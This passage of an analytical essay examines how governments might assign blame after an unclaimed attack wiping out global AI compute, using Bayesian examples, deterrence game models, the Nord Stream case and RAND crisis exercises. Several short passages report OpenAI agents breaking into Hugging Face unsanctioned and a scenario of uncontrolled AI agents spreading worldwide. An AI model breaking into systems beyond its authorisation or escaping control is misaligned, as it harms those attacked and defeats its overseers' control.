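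Another reader asked whether a state could escape punishment by blaming a small part of its own security forces. Press replied by imagining an adviser who suggests that Iran's supreme leader give nuclear bombs to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia Iran sponsors, and then say a rogue officer stole them. He predicted that the leader would have the adviser hanged. The reply is convincing for nuclear weapons, since no leader would risk his country on his enemies believing such a story. A company that said someone had copied its model would be more likely to be believed, and its claim might be true.

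Lieber and Press also doubt that a victim would wait for certainty. The Wilson Quarterly quotes them asking whether "lingering doubts" about Iran's role would stop Israel from retaliating after a Hezbollah bombing. Israel would have only one serious suspect, but after the loss of the world's AI computing there might be three, and observers could disagree about which one the evidence implicated.

### A worked example

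A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that, from motive and past behaviour alone, an observer puts the probability that state A did it at 45 per cent, state B at 35 per cent, the leading AI developer at 15 per cent and anyone else at 5 per cent. The observer then estimates how likely each suspect was to have the necessary ability: 5 per cent for each state, 60 per cent for the developer and 1 per cent for the others.

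The observer combines the two sets of figures using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The observer multiplies each suspect's initial probability by that suspect's chance of having the ability, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. For the developer, the product is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. The sum for all suspects is 0.1305, so the probability that the developer is the attacker rises from 15 to about 69 per cent.

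A second observer agrees with everything except the estimate for state A. This observer believes A has a secret AI programme and puts A's chance of having the ability at 40 per cent.

| Suspect | Initial suspicion | Chance of having the ability | First observer's conclusion | Second observer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 45% | 5% (second observer: 40%) | 17.2% | 62.5% |
| State B | 35% | 5% | 13.4% | 6.1% |
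| Leading developer | 15% | 60% | 69.0% | 31.3% |
| Others | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Both observers reason correctly from the same attack and the same initial suspicions, but they identify different culprits. Their disagreement about State A's ability need not be large for this to happen. State A and the developer become equally suspect when an observer puts A's chance of having the ability at 20 per cent, because A began with three times the developer's share of suspicion.

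Each government also knows more than outsiders do about whether it carried out the attack. Suppose state A is innocent and its leaders are sure of it. They would rule A out and, using the first observer's estimates, put the probability of responsibility at about 83 per cent for the developer and 16 per cent for B. If B's leaders are just as sure of their own innocence but share the second observer's belief in A's secret programme, they would put it at about 67 per cent for A and 33 per cent for the developer. Each government would find the other's conclusion hard to accept, especially if the developer was based in A and B suspected the two of working together.

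Knowing which machines survived could change the result again. Suppose state B's data centres are still running, and the first observer thinks this is four times as likely if B was the attacker as if anyone else was. The observer's suspicion of B would rise from 13 to 38 per cent, and suspicion of the developer would fall to 49 per cent. If B's machines survived only because they used different chips, the observer would have moved further from the truth.

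Real officials would not have exact figures, and they would not separate ability from motive as the example does, since a state that badly wanted to carry out such an attack would have worked on the means. The example also assumes only one culprit. Still, mistaken beliefs about secret programmes have had serious consequences before. Lieber and Press note that the fear of a state giving terrorists a nuclear weapon was a key justification for invading Iraq in 2003. Inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons there.

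In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) mathematically model a defender who faces several possible attackers, sees only an unreliable signal of who attacked, and wants to punish only the guilty one. The ability needed to disable the world's AI computing would be a signal of this kind, but many defenders would receive it at once and interpret it differently. The public would also be guessing, with less information. Schulzke, in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, argues that researchers have mostly treated attribution as a matter for experts, and should consider how uncertainty about the attacker affects the public's understanding of the threat.

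### What would lengthen the list of suspects

In the example, the developer is the main suspect because it is far more likely than the others to have the ability. If that gap were smaller, the attack would be weaker evidence of who was behind it. Suppose the first observer's estimate of the chance that each state has the ability rose from 5 to 30 per cent. Suspicion would then be 41 per cent for A, 32 per cent for B and 27 per cent for the developer. If every suspect were equally likely to have the ability, the attack would not change the observer's initial suspicions.

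Recent tests suggest that the best closed models have only a short lead in hacking ability over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the lead was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

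The estimate may not hold for newer models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI does not know whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Two rival companies had thus reached a similar level within weeks, so correctly inferring that "the leading developer" was responsible might not have identified the company.

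The hacking ability of frontier models is also growing fast. AISI measures it partly by the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of every eight months. The two April models exceeded earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An observer relying on the previous year's test results could therefore badly underestimate several suspects.

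None of these evaluations shows that an AI system could disable the world's AI computing. One of AISI's main simulations, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 computers with no active defenders, which a human expert could break through in roughly 20 hours. The world's AI chips belong to rival companies in many countries, whose security teams would respond to an attack. Nobody could use published tests to justify a figure like the 60 per cent in the example. Observers would have to guess, and would probably guess higher for organisations they already distrusted.

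A state that copied the leading developer's model would also gain much of that developer's ability, if it had enough chips to run the model, and other governments might not know about the theft. Then even strong evidence that a particular model was used in the attack would not identify the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues count model theft among the acts that rival states may already consider, so investigators could not dismiss this possibility.

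Motive would be a poor guide to the attacker if AI agents acted without orders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody at the company wanted them to, and an observer looking for who benefited would have had little reason to suspect OpenAI. The ability shown in such an attack would still point to the right developer. But governments would find it hard to believe that no human had ordered an attack on the world's AI computing, and whether the developer's state would be legally responsible is a separate question.

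The list of suspects may stay fairly short. In an earlier article on Stuxnet, Lindsay concluded that the complexity of building such a weapon slightly favours strong states over weak ones. Stuxnet's builders needed skilled programmers, a test site and detailed knowledge of their target, and a downloaded model supplies only part of this. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that operations like Stuxnet have so far required states or highly skilled operatives, but they expect AI to bring such attacks within reach of individuals and small groups. If they are right, governments could no longer rule out suspects for being too small.

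### The fear that the ability itself would cause

An attack shows that somebody is able to carry it out, even if nobody learns who. Symantec's researchers wrote that before Stuxnet, most people would have dismissed such an attack as a film plot. Baezner and Robin describe a clear difference between national cyber strategies before and after Stuxnet. Governments realised that attackers could reach power stations and factories, and started to include these sites in their plans, although no state had claimed responsibility.

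After the loss of the world's AI computing, governments would ask what else the attacker could disable. Someone who had broken into the data centres of every major company might also reach banks, power grids or military communications. A claimant could promise not to attack these, but no one could verify the promise. If nobody claimed the attack, each government would have to consider that any of its suspects might have this ability. It might then prepare against several countries when only one of them, or none, was responsible.

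The reaction to Stuxnet was calmer than some people had feared. States worried that criminals would adapt the worm, but Baezner and Robin, writing in 2017, knew of no modified version. They also think the worm eased tensions in the Middle East for a while, because Iran's nuclear programme no longer seemed an immediate threat. A government that was losing the AI race might feel a similar relief once its rivals' chips were gone. But Stuxnet damaged one plant in one country and gave most governments no reason to think they would be next, whereas a global attack would hit almost all of them.

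How long the fear lasted would depend on whether the attacker could attack again. Companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, and a stolen certificate is useless once the theft is known. If the attacker had relied on an advanced AI system, the attack might also have destroyed the chips it ran on. An attacker that had kept some chips back could still run the system and find new flaws. Governments would therefore have a second reason to look for surviving data centres, because their owner might be both the culprit and the only one left with the means to attack again.

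## Blame between great powers when nobody claims the attack

If nobody claimed the attack, each government would have to decide how to treat the rival it already suspected. Suspicion turns into accusation most easily between countries that are close to a conflict. In 1998 the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq when it found intruders taking sensitive data from military computers. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that investigators first attributed them to Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

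Leaders also come under pressure to name someone. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) notes that the American government's slowness to blame Russia for the theft and leak of Democratic Party documents in 2016 caused a public outcry. The government formally accused Russia that October. Later investigations supported the accusation, but a government with much poorer evidence would face the same pressure.

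A government that accuses a rival can publish the evidence that supports its case and withhold the evidence that doesn't. Because governments often have good reasons for secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the missing evidence would strengthen the case or ruin it. Outside experts doubted that North Korea had attacked Sony until the FBI released more of what it knew.

The accused state will deny the attack whether or not it is guilty, and an innocent state can't easily prove that it did nothing. Even if it opened some of its records, the accuser could suspect it of hiding others. When a flood of traffic overwhelmed Estonia's internet in 2007, Estonians blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Estonia punished only one person, an ethnic Russian citizen of Estonia, who paid a fine. His conviction did not settle whether anyone in Moscow had been involved.

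### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried that a third party might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they called a catalytic war. In a typical scenario, a smaller nuclear power secretly destroys an American city, the United States mistakes this for a Soviet attack and retaliates, and the Soviet Union fires back. The third party might want to ruin two stronger countries, or to draw one of them into its own conflict.

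A third party could draw two great powers into conflict with an unclaimed attack only if several conditions held. It would have to be able to do enough damage to provoke one power, in a way that the victim could plausibly attribute to its main rival. The victim would have to blame the rival and retaliate before investigators corrected the mistake. The rival would then have to answer with force, even though it knew it was innocent and might understand why the victim got it wrong. The third party would also have to accept the risk of discovery, which would give both powers a reason to destroy it. Lin points out that an attacker can never be very confident of staying hidden.

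Nuclear missiles made it less likely that a victim would misidentify the attacker, because early-warning systems can detect where a missile comes from. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. A victim would therefore be more likely to misidentify the attacker after an unclaimed attack on the world's AI compute than in most nuclear scenarios. It is less clear that a government would retaliate on a guess, or that an innocent rival would hit back. Two formal models help answer the first question, and one of them also bears on the second.

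### The blame game

Edwards and colleagues describe a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker first decides whether to attack. If it does, it gains *G* and the victim loses *L*. The victim then decides whether to blame the attacker, which can mean anything from a public accusation to a counterattack.

The result depends on whether the attacker is vulnerable and whether the victim is knowledgeable, which the other side may not know. An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it. It might be invulnerable because the victim has no suitable way to retaliate, or because exposure would not embarrass it. A victim is knowledgeable if it can attribute the attack convincingly and tell whether the attacker is vulnerable.

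| | The victim blames | The victim stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable attacker | The attacker loses *l* and the victim gains *g* | The victim pays *N* if it is knowledgeable, *n* if not |
| Invulnerable attacker | The victim pays *c* if it is knowledgeable, *C* if not | The victim pays *N* if it is knowledgeable, *n* if not |

Staying silent after an attack hurts a government at least as much when it knows the culprit as when it doesn't, because people ask why it is doing nothing. If it instead makes an accusation that achieves nothing, the harm is at least as great when it doesn't know the culprit as when it does, because it has blamed somebody on little evidence.

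A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if *N* is greater than *c*, meaning that silence would harm it more than a futile accusation. Otherwise it does better to tolerate the attack, even though it knows who was responsible. Edwards and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why Syrian officials at first kept quiet and did not accuse Israel after it bombed a nuclear site that Syria was still building. They had no good way to retaliate, and an accusation they couldn't act on would have made them look weak.

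A victim that is not knowledgeable has to rely on *v*, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming brings it *g* with probability *v* and costs it *C* with probability 1 − *v*, while silence costs *n*. It should therefore blame the attacker when

*vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* > −*n*, which is the same as *v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

Public pressure lowers this threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. If *C* is 10, *g* is 5 and *n* is 1, the victim should make the accusation when *v* is above 60 per cent. If an outcry raises *n*, the harm the victim suffers by staying silent, from 1 to 7, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, although the victim has learned nothing new about the attacker. If *n* were above 10, the victim would make the accusation whatever its doubts. After the loss of the world's AI compute, the harm from silence would be very high and would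 probably grow for as long as services stayed down.

Edwards and colleagues also find that a victim rarely deters attacks by getting better at attribution. Attackers stop only if they gain less from attacking or lose more when the victim blames them, and an invulnerable attacker never stops. Unequal attribution abilities can also be dangerous. A country that cannot trace attacks and doubts that its rival is vulnerable should expect to become a victim, so it may decide it has little to lose by attacking first. Edwards and colleagues therefore think peace would be more stable if both sides got better at attribution.

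The model covers third parties only in outline. Suppose two countries are at peace and an outsider attacks one of them, or an accident looks like an attack. The victim blames the other country if it believes that country attacked it and the conditions above hold. The players then swap roles, and the accused country attacks its accuser if it expects to gain more than it would lose, which ends the peace. This resembles a catalytic war, except that the outsider need not have intended to start a war between the two.

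The game has only one suspect, which is its main weakness as a guide to a global attack. The formula has no separate term for uncertainty about who did it, because *v* measures whether the suspect is vulnerable. The game also lasts a single round and counts all later retaliation among the costs of blaming, so it cannot show how far a quarrel would escalate. Edwards and colleagues leave out governments that blame a country they know to be innocent, and admit that policymakers would find all of these quantities hard to estimate.

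### How suspicion of one country emboldens others

Baliga and colleagues model several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. It gains a private benefit if it takes the opportunity and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender then receives a signal representing all the evidence about what happened. The signal can miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong country.

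The defender gains *y* if it retaliates against the guilty party and *y* − 1 if it hits an innocent one. If it believes a suspect is guilty with probability *β*, it expects to gain *y* − (1 − *β*) by retaliating, so it retaliates when *β* is greater than 1 − *y*. For example, a defender whose *y* is one quarter retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the suspect is guilty.

Baliga and colleagues' main result is a proof that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the defender becomes less likely to blame them for an attack. Suppose two countries attack equally often and leave identical evidence. After an attack, the defender sees a 50 per cent chance that each is responsible. If the first country starts attacking three times as often as the second, those chances shift to 75 per cent for the first and 25 per cent for the second. The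 second country now has less to fear from retaliation, so it attacks more often as well.

A government that blames its main rival for every serious attack makes it easier for others to attack without being blamed. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, criticise American strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. They warn that this tempts other adversaries to attack, and that hitting back hard after every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a much larger conflict. Their model also predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate countries that already have a reputation for aggression. If a third party attacked the world's AI compute, the first state suspected might be the one it had tried to imitate.

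Better evidence doesn't always help the defender. In an invented example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran may face attacks from Israel or Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, but the ones it detects never look clearly Saudi. Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50 per cent. Iran then becomes able to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough to retaliate after an apparently Saudi attack, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. This makes Iran less sure who is behind the apparently Israeli attacks as well. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

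Seeking certainty can have a similar effect. If American analysts discovered a piece of code that only North Korea used, they might hesitate to blame North Korea for any attack from its servers that did not contain that code. Baliga and colleagues still think that a defender can strengthen deterrence by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. The best policy may be to retaliate less after attacks that are especially hard to attribute.

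The model shows how the wrong country could become the main suspect, but it leaves out the war that might follow. In the model, an innocent country that suffers retaliation does not hit back, and no attacker cares what happens to the other suspects. Someone trying to cause a catalytic war, however, would want the defender to punish the wrong country. The model is also about deterring attacks that might happen again, and deterrence would already have failed once the chips were gone.

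### Nord Stream: four years of disputed blame

On 26 September 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. None of the four was delivering gas at the time. Russia had stopped the flow through Nord Stream 1 some weeks earlier, and Germany had suspended approval of Nord Stream 2 shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody claimed the attack.

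Russia and the West, already adversaries, each suspected the other of blowing up the Nord Stream pipelines. According to DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*, which relays the BBC's reporting, the West suspected Moscow but did not accuse it directly. There were reports of unusual Russian naval movements before the explosions. Vladimir Putin blamed the "Anglo-Saxons", meaning the United States and Britain, which both denied it. In 2023 the American journalist Seymour Hersh, citing a source, wrote that US Navy divers had planted the explosives with Norwegian help and that President Biden had made the decision. The Pentagon denied this too, according to Kurir's *OPTUŽEN UKRAJINAC*.

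Russia took the dispute to the UN Security Council, where it proposed an independent international inquiry in March 2023. Only Russia, China and Brazil voted for it. The other twelve members abstained, and several said the national investigations should finish first. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the United States and Britain of obstructing an objective inquiry.

Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations into the Nord Stream explosions in February 2024 without naming a culprit. Sweden said it had no jurisdiction. Denmark concluded that somebody had sabotaged the pipelines, but found insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark. The Kremlin complained that it had repeatedly asked for information and received none, so the inquiries did not persuade Russia.

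German investigators continued, and their evidence pointed away from all the powers that had been accusing each other. They concentrated on the *Andromeda*, a sailing yacht that a group had hired in Rostock with forged documents, and reported traces of underwater explosives on board. Prosecutors allege that a team of seven placed at least four charges of 14 to 27 kilograms each on the pipelines, at a depth of 70 to 80 metres. According to prosecutors quoted in Fakti.bg's *Under increased security measures in Hamburg! Trial of Nord Stream explosions begins*, the team wanted to end the gas supplies for good and deprive Russia of money for its war.

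German prosecutors say that Serhii Kuznetsov, a former officer in Ukraine's special forces, led the team that attacked the Nord Stream pipelines on behalf of Ukrainian state bodies. Italian police arrested him in August 2025, and Italy handed him over to Germany that November. Prosecutors indicted him on 1 July 2026, according to Babel's *The trial of Ukrainian Serhiy Kuznetsov*. His trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October. The charges include a war crime because the pipelines were civilian property. Kuznetsov and the Ukrainian government deny involvement. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Serhii Kuznetsov, The Ukrainian Ex-Officer On Trial Over Nord Stream?*, his lawyers say the evidence does not connect him to the attack and argue that the pipelines were a legitimate target.

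A second suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravlyov, is fighting extradition from Croatia, which detained him in August 2026. A Polish court had refused to send him to Germany the year before, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage*.

Kuznetsov's lawyers asked the court to drop the case because Ukrainian secrecy rules prevented him from speaking freely. The judges refused on 27 October, according to Anews' *German court orders Nord Stream sabotage trial of former Ukrainian officer* (2026). In November they rejected a damages claim from the pipeline's operator. They reasoned that the company could not sue the man who carried out the attack if Ukraine had ordered it, and that if Ukraine had not, the claim would hold up the trial for at least two years. In *Причастность режима Зеленского и атмосфера, как на похоронах* (2026), Ukraina.ru, a Russian state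 outlet hostile to Kyiv, quotes the judges on President Volodymyr Zelensky's recent denial that Ukraine ever officially took part in such an operation. They observed that this left open an unofficial one. The court held its eleventh hearing on 1 December, according to Lenta.ru's *Стали известны новые детали по делу о подрыве «Северных потоков»* (2026), and had not yet reached a verdict.

Who gave the order is still the least certain part of the case. Some media reports say that Ukraine's army chief at the time, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, oversaw the operation without Zelensky's knowledge. But according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Zelensky had approved it orally.

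### Would governments be as patient about AI compute?

If the German prosecutors are right, the first suspicions on both sides were wrong. Russia and the Western powers still did not go to war over the pipelines. A Western government that had retaliated against Russia in October 2022 would have punished it for an attack for which a Ukrainian is now on trial.

Patience was fairly easy after the Nord Stream explosions, which killed nobody and interrupted no deliveries. Western governments had not formally accused Russia, so they had no threat to carry out, and the investigations gave everyone a reason to wait. In terms of the blame game, staying silent did little harm, while a mistaken accusation could have been very dangerous because Russia has nuclear weapons. We can also learn little from the case about a deliberate attempt at catalytic war, because the alleged aim was to cut off Russia's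 income, and Russia and the West were already avoiding a direct war over Ukraine for other reasons.

The German government, which supports Ukraine, has avoided commenting on the trial of a Ukrainian man, while the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) uses the case to demand an end to aid for Ukraine and a return to Russian gas. Russia still accuses Germany of failing to investigate properly. A conviction might not end the dispute, because Russia could still refuse to accept that Ukraine had acted alone.

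A global loss of AI compute would make it much harder for governments to stay silent about who was responsible. People would notice the missing services every day, and armed forces that depended on AI might fear that a rival would exploit their weakness. But retaliation would not restore the lost chips, and replacing them would take long enough to allow a serious investigation. Governments would probably wait before using force, though not for four years. They would raise military alerts and impose sanctions much sooner, and a rival that knew it was innocent could easily mistake an alert for preparation for war.

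### RAND's crisis exercises

A crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency offers some evidence of how American officials might reason in the first days after an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which the research organisation RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including all 11 in the last run, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of American departments and agencies prepare advice for the president.

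Each exercise lasted two hours and had two stages. In the first, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second stage, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

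In every run the players discussed who was most likely to have carried out the attack, and one of their central questions was whether China was involved. They wanted a different response for each suspect. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an uncontrolled AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while also asking for its help.

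The players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. After a global loss of AI compute, some of these steps would come too late because the data centres would already be down. This would leave fewer harmless options for officials who wanted to be seen doing something.

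Fear of further attacks made the players respond more aggressively. They said they would favour preventive action, even if it was disruptive, if they could not tell whether another attack was coming. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. This is the most worrying result for a global attack on AI compute, where nobody would know at first whether the attacker could strike again. It suggests that governments might not wait as they did over Nord Stream, even if they were just as unsure who was to blame.

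The exercises are weak evidence about what a real government would do. All the players were advising an American president, and nobody played China, which would have had suspicions of its own. The scenario included military options against suspected states, so the players did not come up with that idea unprompted. Smith and colleagues report the reasoning from the discussions but do not say how many players suspected China or what each group finally recommended. The players also got the right answer after a week, whereas a real government might have to act on its first guess for months.

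### The incident channel between the United States and China

Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with an uncontrolled AI, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced something similar. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council, which both said the two countries had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for communicating about incidents. Neither quoted passage explained what would count as an incident or who would answer a call.

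The channel still seemed unfinished in November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries "are establishing" a direct line to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he was about to travel to Shenzhen, where the two sides planned to continue the dialogue. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

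Even a working channel would not make a denial believable, because a guilty government would deny the attack as readily as an innocent one. The channel could help if an innocent government used it to share something that a guilty one would be reluctant to, such as records of the damage to its own data centres or samples of the code found there. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the source of their breach by comparing credentials in this way. But the two companies had no military secrets to protect from each other, and records detailed enough to convince Washington or Beijing might also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit later.

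The channel would be more useful for warnings. A government that learned of a dangerous AI system on its own territory could report it before the damage spread, and its rival would have some reason to believe the report because it would be embarrassing to make. If a government had honestly reported several smaller incidents, its later denials would also be more credible. That record would take years to build, and the channel is only months old. The channel also connects only two governments, and an accusation might involve a third country or a company.

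A government might also deny the attack sincerely and be wrong. For four days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach in July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. If Beijing had asked Washington during those days whether an American developer was behind it, Washington could honestly have said only that it knew of none. A government that gave a firmer denial and had to withdraw it would be much less likely to be believed the next time.

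## When silence lets a victim refrain from retaliation

An unclaimed attack can lead a government to blame the wrong rival, but silence can also help a government that has correctly identified the attacker and would prefer not to fight. If neither side mentions the attack, the public has less to be angry about, and the victim can choose not to retaliate without looking weak.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

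Soviet pilots secretly fought American forces during the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. The United States detected them but did not say so publicly. The secret lasted until the US government declassified its intelligence documents about half a century later, according to Lawfare.

In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson explains this silence by the fear of a larger war. He studied how powerful states secretly took part in foreign wars from the First World War to the American occupation of Iraq. Other major powers almost always found out, but secrecy was still useful because it kept the public out of the dispute.

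A government that discovers a rival's secret involvement can expose it or keep quiet. Exposure embarrasses the rival but may provoke hawks in both countries. Shulsky's review of *Secret Wars* (2019) explains that secrecy spares leaders public demands to "win the war". If Americans had read in 1951 that Soviet airmen were shooting down American airmen, President Truman would probably have found it harder to confine the fighting to Korea.

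The Hudson Institute's review of *Secret Wars* describes how silence also lets each side show that it cares about keeping the war limited as well as about winning. A state shows this by accepting the disadvantages of acting covertly, and a rival that finds out shows it by not using the discovery as propaganda. Neither has to trust the other's promises, because each can see the other giving up an advantage. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a discussion of the book among scholars, treats this as collusion, which can occur even between entrenched enemies.

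Carson's theory covers a fairly narrow set of cases. Small Wars Journal (2020) describes them as interventions by rivals in an existing conflict, such as the Soviet Union's in Korea and the United States' in Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion. The fighting took place in somebody else's country. A government whose own data centres had been destroyed would have angrier citizens and far more witnesses, so Carson's cases are only a loose analogy for an attack on AI compute.

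### Denials that nobody believes

In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones for which the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many famous operations never met this standard and were open secrets. American newspapers, for example, reported on the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

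In 1964, British officials allowed for open secrets by distinguishing untraceable operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's part, from deniable ones, in which there was real evidence against Britain but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen was not untraceable, since President Nasser of Egypt knew who was running it and sent them a Christmas card.

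Cormac and Aldrich think an open secret can prevent escalation even though nobody believes the denial. An open admission would invite condemnation and retaliation, but after an implausible denial the victim can publish its evidence if it wants to retaliate, or behave as if the question were still open if it doesn't. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich believe the lack of acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis.

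Cormac and Aldrich also see drawbacks. Britain hoped that raids by its special forces in Indonesia in the 1960s would deter the Indonesian army, but communication within that army was so poor that the message did not get through. Ambiguity also leads to rumours. In occupied Iraq, many people believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment for shipment to Israel. Cormac and Aldrich warn that such rumours can increase tension in the long run, even if the ambiguity helps the attacker at first.

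### The reactor at Al Kibar

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, that Israel believed was a nuclear reactor. Israel did not acknowledge the attack. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and did not retaliate. Israel officially admitted the strike in March 2018, after more than a decade of silence (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*).

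Israel had openly claimed its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, so its silence about the 2007 strike on Syria was not simply habit. Silence suited both governments. To make a full public case against Israel, Syria would have had to explain what the building was, which would have drawn attention to a project it had hidden from international inspectors. Because Israel did not boast about the strike, Syria's leaders did not have to respond to a public humiliation.

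This worked under unusual conditions. Syria was the only victim, and its government could decide alone what to tell its people. The target was secret, so ordinary Syrians lost no service and had no reason to ask what had happened. The government also had a strong reason to hide its loss. And Syria presumably knew who had done it, so it could understand Israel's silence as an offer to end the matter.

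Syria might have held back anyway because it had no good way to retaliate, which is how Edwards and colleagues explain its early silence. Both explanations may be true, and one case is not enough to tell them apart. The calm after Israel's admission in 2018 does not show that silence had been unnecessary, because Syria had by then been in a civil war for seven years.

Israel's silence meant that Syria could ignore the strike in public. But Cormac and Aldrich say that Israel also wanted to show its resolve to Iran, which required Iran to work out who was responsible. Someone who attacked the world's AI compute would find it much harder to warn one government while sparing another embarrassment, because all of them would be dealing with the same blackout.

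### Experiments with denied attacks

An experiment can isolate the effect of a denial better than historical cases can, because real leaders tend to deny an attack when they expect the denial to work. In September 2022, researchers gave 954 Americans a fictional news report in which warships sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. In the report, independent observers said the warships looked Iranian. Some participants then read that Iran had claimed responsibility, and the others read that Iran had denied it.

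The denial reduced participants' preference for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Support for airstrikes was 22 per cent lower than after a claim, and support for war was 19 per cent lower. The researchers estimated that doubt about who was responsible explained about a third of the overall effect, less worry about America's reputation explained 22 per cent, and a weaker sense of insult explained 10 per cent.

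The researchers repeated the test on 477 people with Qatar, a friendlier country, as the attacker. The effect was about 50% larger. In July 2023 they made Iran the attacker again and gave 492 people much stronger evidence, including satellite images and intelligence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The effect shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, it made no significant difference whether Russia admitted or denied responsibility.

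So a denial probably calms the public mostly while there is still room for doubt. It would help an attacker more in the first days after a loss of AI compute than after a convincing investigation. The Iranian scenario is also milder than a global attack, since two sunken tankers would not disrupt most respondents' daily lives.

### Does it matter if the attack is digital?

Americans seem less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects (Kreps and Schneider 2019). In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) doubted that the use of computers was itself the reason. Cyberattacks also tend to take longer to discover and to be harder to attribute, and either could make people more cautious.

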